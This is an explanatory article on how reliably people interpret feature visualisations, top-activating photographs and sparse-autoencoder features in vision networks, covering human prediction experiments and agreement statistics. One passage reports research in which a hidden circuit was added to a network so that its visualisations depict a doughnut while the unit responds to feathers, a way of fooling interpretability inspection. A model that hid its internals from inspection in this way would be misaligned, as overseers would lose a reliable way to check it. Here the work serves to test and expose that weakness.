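# How reliably people interpret visual summaries of neural network features

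## What the pictures are and what a reader infers from them

An image-recognition network is a long calculation that turns the pixel values of a picture into an output, such as the probability that the picture shows a dog. The calculation runs in layers, and each layer uses the numbers from the one before to produce new ones. Training sets the rules for producing these numbers by adjusting millions of weights until the outputs are right often enough, so the people who built a network usually cannot say what a given number in the middle of it stands for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and for vision networks they do much of this work by looking at pictures. A researcher gathers pictures that make one part of the network respond strongly and writes down what they have in common, such as dog snouts or curved edges. How reliable that description is depends on how the pictures were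 obtained and on how much the researcher takes the description to claim.

### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually study a *unit*, meaning one neuron or one channel of the network. The number a unit produces for an image is its *activation*. In a convolutional network, the design behind most of the older results, a channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of numbers. Researchers average these numbers or take the largest to get one activation per image. Some authors use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid, while *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the whole channel.

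A *feature* is whatever a unit responds to, such as fur or a wheel, or whatever a *direction* (a weighted combination of the units in a layer) responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) centres its account on directions partly because single units often lack a single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, activates strongly on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a unit is called *polysemantic* because it responds to several unrelated things. Deciding whether things are unrelated takes judgement. A unit that responds to dog heads both in profile and face-on responds to things that look different, yet few people would refuse to call it a dog-head detector. Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic units form because they let a network represent features with fewer units. A network can spread its car feature over several units that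 respond mainly to dogs, and later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a layer's activations, written as a vector h, and computes a much longer list z = ReLU(Eh + e), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz + d. Training chooses E, e, D and d to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z), where S(z) is the sum of the entries of z, so the autoencoder has to rebuild h accurately while keeping most entries at zero. Each entry counts as a feature with its own direction in the layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 24,576 entries for CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. Researchers hope that each entry has one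 meaning, but the penalty only favours having few active entries, so somebody still has to look at pictures for each one and decide what it represents.

### How researchers make the pictures

*DORA* (2022) divides the pictures that strongly activate a unit into those found in a dataset and those made by optimisation. A *feature visualisation* is the second kind. To make one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the image x that maximises the unit's activation a(x), written argmaxₓ a(x). *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the methods for doing this, which it calls *activation maximisation*, and credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others. The usual procedure starts from random noise. The program works out whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the activation, shifts all the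 pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each new x is the old x plus a small step size times the gradient ∂a/∂x. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 of these steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. The objective is still in use, for instance in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

Maximising a(x) alone mostly produces speckle. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of an older classifier. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees nothing recognisable in it. Researchers therefore maximise a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty, called a *regulariser*, chosen to be large for unnatural images.

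A toy example shows how the smoothness penalty can remove what a unit responds to. An image has two neighbouring pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the unit's activation is 3p − q. At mid-grey, with both pixels at 0.5, the activation is 1. One step of size 0.1 along the gradient (3, −1) gives p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, with an activation of 2. Further steps end at p = 1 and q = 0, a hard edge with an activation of 3. If we subtract a smoothness penalty of 2(p − q)² from the activation, the highest-scoring image is instead p = 1 and q = 0.75, a nearly uniform pale patch with an activation of only 2.25. This image has lost most of the contrast that the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* notes the same drawback in real images, where smoothing suppresses genuine edges along with the noise.

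Smoothing is the crudest option. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. A stronger option restricts the search to images that a separate generator network can produce. This gives the most photographic results but also the most doubtful ones, because Nguyen and colleagues warn that a viewer can't tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that existing methods still give repetitive patterns and irrelevant content on modern networks. Their method drops maximisation and instead adjusts the image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs.

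A program finds *top-activating images* without optimisation. It runs the network over a dataset, sorts the images by the unit's activation and keeps the highest few. These are real photographs, so they also contain many things unrelated to the unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the unit may be responding to either the bird or the branch.

A *heatmap* is meant to narrow this down by colouring the parts of the photograph that matter. Some heatmaps show where the activation is high, and others, called *attribution* or relevance maps, estimate how much each part contributed to a later result. The two kinds can highlight different parts. Görgün and colleagues traced a neuron that detects ears back to two neurons in an earlier block, one active on the ears and the other on the background. Both activation maps were bright, but only the ear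 activity was relevant to the ear detector.

A *collage* is a set of such images placed side by side to summarise one feature or group of features. A common format is nine top-activating photographs. The interactive viewer *SUMMIT* pairs photographs with feature visualisations.

A *clustered map* is a two-dimensional layout that places activations or features near one another when an algorithm rates them as similar. The best-known kind is the activation atlas from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), in which each grid cell shows a feature visualisation of the average activation in that cell.

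### Three claims from one panel

In an invented example, a collage for one unit holds nine close-up photographs of dogs, with heatmaps brightest around the nose and mouth. Beside them is a feature visualisation full of dark noses and fur. A reader who writes "dog snouts" underneath could be making any of three claims.

In the most modest reading, the note is a *name* that records what the pictures have in common and is easier to remember than an index number. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares feature visualisations to variable names in a program and says they are not meant to capture a neuron's whole behaviour. A name is good if it fits the pictures, as "dog snouts" fits the nine photographs.

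The reader may instead mean that the unit responds to snouts and little else. This is a claim of *selectivity*, and it concerns thousands of photographs outside the panel. Suppose a researcher runs the unit on 10,000 more photographs, and 200 activate it above half its maximum. Of these, 120 show snouts and 80 show fur hats, teddy bears and a shaggy rug. The name still fits the whole panel, but it fits only 60 per cent of the strong responses. Stevens and colleagues found a real case in DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. They searched for a "Brazil" feature and found one that was active on Brazilian scenes, but the images that activated it most in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, were of lamps.

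A synthetic image that maximises one unit's activation doesn't necessarily show what is specific to that unit, because the optimisation places no limit on other units' activations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image optimised for the class "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, so it may show nothing specific to either animal.

The strongest version of the claim is *causal*, that the snout drives the activation. Testing it requires altering an image. Suppose a researcher paints out the snout in one of the nine photographs and the activation falls from 9.0 to 8.1, a drop of 10 per cent. Painting out the surrounding fur instead reduces it to 2.0, a drop of 78 per cent. The unit responds to fur, and the snouts were there because dogs have both. If every one of the 10,000 photographs that showed fur had also shown a snout, the selectivity claim would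 have passed its test even though the causal claim was wrong. The causal claim can also be true when the selectivity claim is false, as when snouts drive a polysemantic unit whenever they appear but headlights drive it in other photographs.

A single optimised image for one unit in InceptionV1 shows eyes and downward curves, so a reader might infer that the unit detects the tops of dog heads. *Feature Visualization* presents several deliberately different images generated for the same unit. Some had no eyes, so the interpretation had to be broadened to fur texture. Dataset photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another group of units often activates strongly at the edges of objects, so a reader might call them "boundary detectors". *High-Low Frequency Detectors* rejects that name because the units also respond where fine texture meets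 coarse texture and no object ends.

Olah and colleagues argue that a feature visualisation already establishes a causal link, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. The image does show that the synthetic pattern is enough to activate the unit, but the part a reader names may not be what activates it in a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment on a captioning network that illustrates this. Researchers optimised images until the network gave the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images contained branches but no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the caption still mentioned a bird.

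Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1 illustrates what a well-supported reading takes. They give seven lines of evidence that certain units detect curves. Two are feature visualisations and dataset photographs. The others include drawn curves at controlled angles, an analysis of the weights, and a replacement circuit whose weights the researchers set by hand. Even with this evidence, they allow that the units might also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

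### Three meanings of reliability

People who call a reading reliable may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others. They may mean *agreement*, that several readers working separately describe the same panel in the same way. They may mean *prediction*, that someone who knows the reading can tell which of two new photographs will activate the feature more. Or they may mean that the picture itself is *representative*, that the network processes it much as it processes ordinary images.

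Readers can agree on what a picture shows and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and switches the signal accordingly. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation depicts a doughnut. Readers would presumably agree on "doughnut", which would be useless for predicting the unit's response to a photograph. Accuracy figures would not reveal the manipulation, because falsifying every visualisation in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Milder errors can occur without any manipulation. If the nine photographs that most strongly activate the cat-and-car unit all happened to show cats, every reader would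 write "cats" and miss the unit's response to cars.

People can correctly predict which images a feature will respond to even when they disagree about what it represents. Three people might read the snout panel as "snouts", "dog faces" and "fur", but all three would pick a new photograph of a spaniel over one of an office block. Any roughly correct reading is enough to pass a test this easy, so a high score doesn't show that the readers had the same idea, or the correct one.

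A reader can correctly infer what a unit responds to even when the picture is unrepresentative. Geirhos and colleagues studied the output units of an unmodified InceptionV1, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by photographs and feature visualisations of the same class, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A visualisation of the "feather" unit may well show feathers, and so lead a reader to the right answer, even though the earlier layers process it differently from a photograph. The study covers one network and one way of making the images, so the result may not hold for others. It is still a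 serious problem for anyone who uses the pictures to explain how the network processes photographs.

Readers can fail to interpret even representative pictures. Top-activating photographs are ordinary images by definition, yet Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by the units that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture, despite having spent thousands of hours on this network and others like it. *Curve Detectors* calls reading feature visualisations "a bit of a skill".

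There is also a mathematical limit on how well a reader can predict a unit's activations from the extreme images alone. Suppose the activation runs from 0 to 10 and the reader knows only the images that produce those two values. Guessing 5 for every other image is never off by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error: for any rule, there is a function with the same two extreme images on which the rule misses by at least 5 somewhere. This holds even if the reader knows that the function is a trained neural network. But the units researchers study need not resemble this worst case, so experiments are needed to measure how well people predict them.

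Experiments on readers must account for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. A reader who expects snouts will find them in an ambiguous swirl, ask for more pictures of dogs and explain away a picture of a rug. The bias can also enter when researchers make the pictures. According to an essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems, they adjust their regularisers and settings by eye and keep the changes that make the images more intelligible. Because the pictures are partly selected for legibility, their legibility can't count as evidence that the units themselves are legible. The fine-grained patterns that regularisers remove may be noise, or they may be part of what the unit responds to in photographs; the essay leaves this open. It classes the whole procedure as exploratory, useful for producing hypotheses but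 not for testing them. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a claim about it.

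## Choosing which pictures to show

Authors base their published interpretations of units on different kinds of pictures. Some print one feature visualisation per unit, others print nine top-activating photographs, and others mix the two. A few also print the images that activate the unit least, so that readers can check what those images lack. Heatmaps are another option. The most attractive format isn't necessarily the most informative. Researchers can compare formats by showing people different pictures of the same unit and testing what they have learned about it.

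### Photographs against synthetic images

In one such test, the *forced-choice task*, a participant studies pictures of one unit, the *reference images*, and then picks which of two new photographs, the *query images*, activates the unit strongly. The other activates it weakly. The chance baseline is 50 per cent correct. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the task to compare synthetic images with photographs. To their knowledge, nobody had tested before whether people can predict activations inside a network, as opposed to its final output.

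In the first experiment, ten people who already knew convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units of InceptionV1. The researchers drew 36 of the units at random from all parts of the network and picked the other nine because their visualisations looked easy to interpret. Every participant worked under three conditions: with synthetic reference images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, with reference photographs from ImageNet, and with no reference images. In the first two, participants saw nine images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least. They had unlimited time, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

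Participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. Those who used synthetic images were also slower than those who used photographs, by about 3.7 seconds per correct answer, and less often very confident. The photographs' advantage surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a simple baseline. Photographs worked better in most layers, both where units respond to stripes and colours and where they respond to parts of objects.

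These percentages are close to the best people could do. The researchers wanted an upper limit on how much the pictures can help, so they took the strong query from the top 110 of 50,000 photographs and the weak one from the bottom 20. Telling apart two photographs with middling activations would be harder, and the researchers did not measure how well people do it.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. A participant could pick the query that resembled the references in subject, colour or setting without working out what the unit responds to. For example, if a unit responds to fish and all nine references are underwater scenes, a participant could correctly choose the underwater query without noticing the fish. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units behave on natural images, so natural images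 are the right thing to test on. This is a good reason to use photographs for predicting which other photographs will activate a unit, but it doesn't establish whether participants understood the unit better or only had an easier match to make.

### One picture or nine, with or without contrast

Suppose a unit ignores grass, but grass appears in 30 per cent of the photographs that activate the unit. A reader who sees one top-activating photograph has a 30 per cent chance of seeing grass, and might then wrongly label the unit "grass". If the reader sees nine unrelated photographs instead, the chance that all of them contain grass is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. More pictures should therefore help most when the irrelevant content varies from one to the next.

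Borowski and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73 per cent with a photograph and about 65 per cent with a synthetic image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. The extra images therefore raised scores by about 18 points for photographs but only about 7 for synthetic images. One plausible reason is that synthetic images of the same unit tend to look alike. Although the program pushed them to differ, they all came from the same optimisation, whereas the photographs show different scenes.

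The weakly activating images also helped, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions. Some of that benefit may have come from ruling out the query that resembled the weak images, which participants could do without any idea of what the unit responds to. Comparing strong and weak images can still help a researcher describe the unit. If the strong images all show striped animals and the weak ones include plain animals, "animal" is too broad a description.

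The figure for synthetic images fell from 82 per cent in the first experiment to 72 in the second, although the format was the same. The figure for photographs barely changed, from 92 to 91. The second experiment included 13 lay people, but they did about as well as the ten experts, so they can't explain the drop. It also used different units, which probably matter more. Anyone who quotes the 82 per cent for synthetic images should quote the 72 as well.

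Lay people did about as well as experts, so researchers can recruit participants for such tests from the general public. This also suggests that the task relies more on ordinary visual matching than on knowledge of networks.

The experiments also tested the common suspicion that authors publish the best-looking visualisations. In the first experiment, people scored only slightly better on the nine hand-picked units than on the 36 random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for either kind of picture. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor problem. The evidence is weak, though, because only ten people judged the nine hand-picked units, which all came from the same type of branch in the network, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also measures only how well people choose between two extreme photographs,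 and they can do this well for a unit even when its description is wrong.

Participants disagreed widely about whether the synthetic images were intuitive. The average rating was neutral on a scale from −100 to +100, and some people said afterwards that the images were exhausting to interpret. The units that people found easy tended to show clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones had varied reference images or no recognisable concept. Yet the researchers report that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly but couldn't explain why.

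### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images can respond to these results by arguing that photographs may be good for matching but also show whatever usually accompanies the cause of an activation. They can argue that an optimised image should isolate the cause and so help the reader understand it better.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the activation. In their *occlusion task*, both query images are copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a flat-coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. A program tries the square in every position and keeps the copies with the lowest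 and highest activation. The participant then picks the one that activates the unit more.

The photograph of a dog from the previous section shows why this is a stricter test. Painting out the snout lowered its activation from 9.0 to 8.1, while painting out the fur lowered it to 2.0. A reader who had written "dog snouts" would expect the copy without the snout to have the lower activation, and would choose wrongly. Both copies show the same dog on the same lawn, so the reader can't choose between them by their overall resemblance to the references.

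The experiments involved 323 crowd workers, 250 of them in the main comparison. Each person saw one of five kinds of reference, with 50 people per kind, and answered 18 questions about units from nine layers of InceptionV1. The accuracies were:

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

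People who saw reference pictures of any kind did better than people who saw none, by a statistically significant margin, but there was no significant difference between the kinds of picture. The improvement was also small. People without references answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and people who saw synthetic images answered 67 per cent correctly, which is about one mistake in six removed. Some rules that use no references come close to this. Always choosing the copy in which the square covers the plainer part of the photograph is correct 63 per cent of the time, as is always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible.

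Careless answering is unlikely to explain the low scores. Participants had to pass several hidden checks, and the two lead researchers, who took the test themselves, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Scores varied a great deal between units. People did well on one that apparently responds to yellow and black but scored clearly below chance on another. They also did better when the two squares had very different effects. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this as the difference between the two remaining activations divided by the original activation, which for the dog would be (8.1 − 2.0) / 9.0, or 0.68.

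Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task with crowd workers and again found the ten-point lead for photographs, so the change of participants can't explain why it vanished. The change of task is a more likely explanation, because once both queries showed the same scene, photographs lost the advantage of resembling the right answer. Some of the 92 per cent in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from matching similar-looking pictures, as the objection supposed.

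The result does not support the claim about causes, but it does not refute it either. The experiment tested whether people can use the pattern in an optimised image to find the cause in a photograph, and on average they did no better than people who had looked at photographs. The score for synthetic images was 67 per cent, give or take 4, and the lowest score for an alternative was 66, give or take 3. The difference is 1 point, give or take √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the data are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of 4 points to an advantage of 6. A large general advantage is very unlikely. The square also has a fixed size and shape, so it may cover only part of the cause or cover other things along with it.

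The partly blurred photographs are the closest these experiments come to testing heatmaps. The researchers found where covering the image with a square reduced the activation most, then kept that patch sharp and blurred everything else. Participants scored no higher than with ordinary photographs, even though they could see where the important part was. Perhaps a sharp patch is hard to identify without its surroundings, or perhaps knowing the place in nine photographs doesn't tell people what to look for in a tenth. A heatmap leaves the surroundings visible and might do better, but until somebody shows that it does, it is a convenience rather than a proven aid to prediction.

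### Newer synthetic images

Both experiments applied the 2017 visualisation method to an even older network. On more recent networks, that method often produces images full of fine repetitive texture. Fel, Boissin and colleagues proposed a remedy called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and changes only the phases to maximise the activation. In symbols, the image is x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}), where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The optimisation can't fill the image with fine texture because the total amount is fixed in advance. It can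 still produce shapes because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for an occlusion task and dropped 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for analysis. Each person saw images made by the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images with a transparency mask, or no images. The questions covered three networks, including a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images made by the 2017 method. The 2017 method's images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

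The researchers report the differences as changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Relative to no pictures, the change was 0.92 for MACO without the mask and 0.69 with it, which implies 0.26 for the 2017 method. For someone who scores 60 per cent without pictures (odds of 1.5 to 1), a change of 0.92 multiplies the odds by e^0.92, about 2.5, and raises the score to 79 per cent. The older method would raise it to 66 per cent. MACO's sizeable improvement undermines any claim that synthetic images as such are useless for this task.

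The experiment doesn't show that MACO images are as good as photographs, because no group saw photographs instead. All the units also came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as broccoli or cowboy boot. If participants can recognise a boot in the picture, they only have to find it in the photograph. A unit in the middle of a network may respond to something that has no name, and a recognisable picture may help much less there. The transparency mask, a second attempt to help readers by marking the important region, fades out the parts of the image that mattered little during optimisation. It made no significant difference.

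In a pilot for this study, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, and people who saw no pictures scored 83 per cent. One of the two squares often fell on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, they moved that square to a different object or to another part of the same object. A score from an occlusion task therefore means little without the score of people who saw no pictures.

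Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising one unit, by giving 42 people an occlusion task on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. On units inside the network, people scored 95 per cent with VITAL images, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with images in the 2017 style. On output units, the figures were 100, 93 and 90 per cent. VITAL scored highest, but all these scores are very high for a task on which earlier participants got 67 per cent. The questions may have been easy, and the researchers report no group without pictures. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for output units and 126 for inner units. If those were the totals, VITAL led MACO by three answers on output units and eight on inner units.

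In a separate study, 58 people judged images instead of making predictions. They rated from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted a given class name, and how well an image for an inner unit fitted photographs that activate it. They then described images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description came to the correct class name. VITAL did best in all three parts. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the class name biases the first part. The second part favours VITAL because it was built to produce images that resemble strongly activating photographs. The free descriptions are better evidence, since people had no hint, but they show only that a picture is recognisable as its class, not that it improves predictions about an unfamiliar unit.

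Dependence on photographs also makes a synthetic image a weaker check on them. When a researcher finds the same content in top-activating photographs and in a visualisation optimised from noise, the two partly confirm each other because they come from different procedures. A VITAL image, however, inherits whatever is in its reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, the share of VITAL images that CLIP assigned to the right class fell from 67 to 47 per cent. If the reference photographs all share a misleading background, the VITAL image may agree with them only because it has copied that background.

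### What the strongest images leave out

Unlike tests on people, the layer-by-layer check by Geirhos and colleagues measures how the network responds to a visualisation. For each layer, let s be the similarity between the activations of two photographs of the same class, d the similarity for photographs of different classes, and v the similarity between a photograph of a class and a visualisation of that class. The score is (v − d) / (s − d). If s is 0.50, d is 0.30 and v is 0.32, the score is 0.1, so the activations for a visualisation of a cat are hardly more similar to those for photographs of cats than the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane are. The similarity is a rank correlation, so it compares which units respond most to each image and ignores the overall strength of the responses.

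As the previous section reported, the score stayed near zero through about two thirds of InceptionV1. Low scores in the earliest layers would matter little, since a synthetic picture of a cat needn't have the colours and edges of a real one. But the score is also near zero in layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects, where the two pictures should activate some of the same units.

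The score has a weakness that could make visualisations look worse than they are. Photographs of different classes share ordinary light, backgrounds and textures, which contribute to d, and visualisations lack these. A visualisation of "cat" could therefore share some features with real cats and still score zero because it loses as much similarity elsewhere. Even so, someone who feeds that visualisation through the network to see which earlier units contribute will get a list of units that real cats may not activate, so photographs are the right choice for that job. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the check for every new visualisation method, and say that passing it would be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

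Their theorem concerns a limitation that improving image quality cannot remove. Suppose two units respond to fur, and let p be the proportion of the image that fur covers, from 0 to 1. Both have an activation of 0 when there is no fur and 10 when fur fills the image.

- Unit A needs fur almost everywhere. Its activation equals p until p reaches 0.9, and then climbs steeply to 10.
- Unit B needs only a trace. Its activation climbs steeply to 9.1 by the time p reaches 0.1, and from there on equals 9 + p.

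Both units have the same maximising image, a square full of fur, and the same minimising image. A reader who sees these two images will write "fur" for both units. But for a photograph in which a dog covers half the frame, unit A has an activation of 0.5 and unit B has an activation of 9.5. The reader cannot tell from the images which unit is which. A prediction of 5 is off by 4.5 for both units, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Flattening the gentle slopes between the steep parts, so that unit A stays closer to 0 and unit B closer to 10, moves this unavoidable error towards 5, the bound in the theorem.

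The reader can't even tell whether the activation for the half-covered photograph is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds in general, including when the reader knows that the function is a neural network or that it only rises, as in the example. The exceptions require very restrictive assumptions. If the activation depends on a single number and follows a straight line, the two extremes determine every value between them. Knowing a tight enough limit on how much small changes to an image can affect the activation also helps.

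The problem arises however the extreme images are found. Nine top-activating photographs come from one end of the activation range, just as a synthetic image does. A panel that included some photographs with middling activations would let people tell unit A from unit B at once. People do score well above chance, but on tests that used extreme queries, where knowing the extremes helps most.

Neither kind of picture is safe against deliberate manipulation by someone who can alter the network, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

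### Where synthetic images are useful

The strongest argument for synthetic images is that they can separate things that usually occur together in photographs. Nine photographs are enough to rule out grass if it appears in only 30 per cent of the photographs that activate a unit. But suppose a unit responds to dog eyes, and 95 per cent of the photographs with dog eyes also show a snout. The chance that all nine photographs show a snout is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. Most panels for this unit would not let the reader tell eyes from snouts, and adding a few more photographs would barely help. A synthetic image with eyes and no snout would immediately prompt the reader to ask whether the unit responds to eyes alone.

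An average over many units can hide such cases. Suppose that 2 of the 18 units in an occlusion experiment have this problem, and that synthetic images raise accuracy on those two from 50 to 90 per cent but make no difference to the rest. The overall score rises by 40 × 2/18, or 4.4 points, which is within the margin of error calculated above. The results of Zimmermann and colleagues therefore count against using synthetic images as the standard picture for every unit, but they provide little evidence about units whose photographs fit two explanations. An experiment that selected such units on purpose would be a fairer test of the original claim.

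Synthetic images can also suggest ideas that photographs would not, because they aren't limited to what is in a dataset. They sometimes reveal that a network relies on something odd. Görgün and colleagues looked at synthetic images for the inner units that contribute most to the class "pineapple" in ResNet50 and found assorted fruit, which suggests that the network has learned to expect pineapples among other fruit. A researcher can test this guess with photographs of a pineapple on its own. Fel and colleagues note that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to expose a spurious feature, so a method that forces synthetic images to look natural could hide such features.

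Combining photographs with synthetic images is useful for polysemantic units. For one unit in ResNet50, a synthetic image made with MACO mixed content from burritos and the bodies of dogs. Görgün and colleagues grouped the photograph patches that strongly activated the unit, then used VITAL to make a separate synthetic image for each group. The resulting pictures, one of a burrito and one of a dog, made the content of each group easier to see.

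The experiments support showing several top-activating photographs rather than a single image of any kind, with weakly activating photographs beside them for contrast. Adding synthetic images seems to do no harm. In the occlusion task, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did as well as people who saw nine photographs. Synthetic images are most useful when they suggest a different interpretation from the photographs. If the photographs show whole dog faces and the synthetic image shows only eyes, the feature may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. The researcher can then cover the eyes in one of the photographs to see whether the activation falls.

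## Measuring whether people agree on what a feature means

Most of the experiments so far asked people to choose between images, and people can often choose correctly without being able to say what a unit responds to. A researcher who publishes the label "dog snouts" also assumes that other people would describe the same pictures in much the same way. If they would have written "fur" or "puppies", the label depends on who happened to look at the pictures. Checking this takes only the pictures and a few people to describe them, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher collects the descriptions and which ones count as the same.

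### Collecting the readings

To measure agreement, two or more people look at the same panel and write down what the pictures have in common, without first seeing one another's answers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes how researchers labelled about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features from three vision transformers and refined the labels through repeated cross-checking. Cross-checking catches mistakes, but a person who has read someone else's label may accept it even if they couldn't have reached it alone. A team that wants both good labels and a measure of agreement can save the separate answers before discussing them.

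The panels should have no labels. A class name reveals the answer, and the name of a model or visualisation method can sway a reader who has an opinion about it. Even a layer number is a hint to anyone who knows that early layers tend to respond to edges and late ones to objects.

Readers should also answer in their own words before they see any list of options. A list may lead someone who would have written nothing to pick "wheel", and it keeps readers from reporting patterns that its compiler didn't think of. The residual replacement project found features that such a list could miss in the middle layers of its transformers, including some for the space between two objects and for vanishing points. Automatic methods can have the same limitation. Network Dissection, from 2017, compares each unit's activation map with images in which people have marked known concepts, so it can find only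 those concepts. Researchers can later compile the free answers into a list for a new group of readers, whose choices are easier to count.

Readers need to be able to answer "no common theme". A reader who must describe a theme will find one in almost any nine photographs, and two readers may then disagree about a theme that neither of them really saw. It helps to record this answer separately from "there is a pattern, but I can't name it", because "no common theme" suggests that the feature has no single meaning, while a pattern that readers can't name may only mean that English has no convenient word for it.

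### Agreement beyond chance

In the simplest case, two raters judge only whether each feature is interpretable. Suppose they judge 100 features and agree that 80 are interpretable and 5 are not. Only the first rater calls another 8 interpretable, and only the second calls the remaining 7 interpretable. Their raw agreement, the share of features on which they agree, is 85 per cent.

This sounds good, but both raters accept most features, and two people who do that will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it with the formula

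κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall habits but ignored the features. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts.

In the example, the first rater accepts 80 + 8 = 88 features and the second accepts 80 + 7 = 87. By chance, both would accept a feature 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6 per cent of the time and both would reject it 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6 per cent of the time, so pₑ is 0.781. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. This means the raters' agreement is about 7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 22 or so.

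The low value reflects a real problem. At least one rater rejected 20 of the features, but both rejected only 5, so the list of features to discard as uninterpretable would differ greatly between raters.

Kappa also depends on the mix of features. If the same two raters had both accepted 43 features, both rejected 42, and still split 8 to 7 on the rest, their raw agreement would still be 85 per cent, but pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.70. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the features were easy, so careful raters had few chances to agree on a rejection. Publishing all four counts lets readers check for this. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few features. Its approximate standard error is √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), which is 0.16 for the first example. The 95 per cent range is then about 0.31 ± 0.32, so even 100 features may not be enough to rule out chance.

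Cohen's formula covers two raters and treats all disagreements alike. *Fleiss' kappa* covers more raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* can also account for how far apart two answers are, so that a 4 and a 5 on a rating scale count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Its formula is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 again means agreement at chance level.

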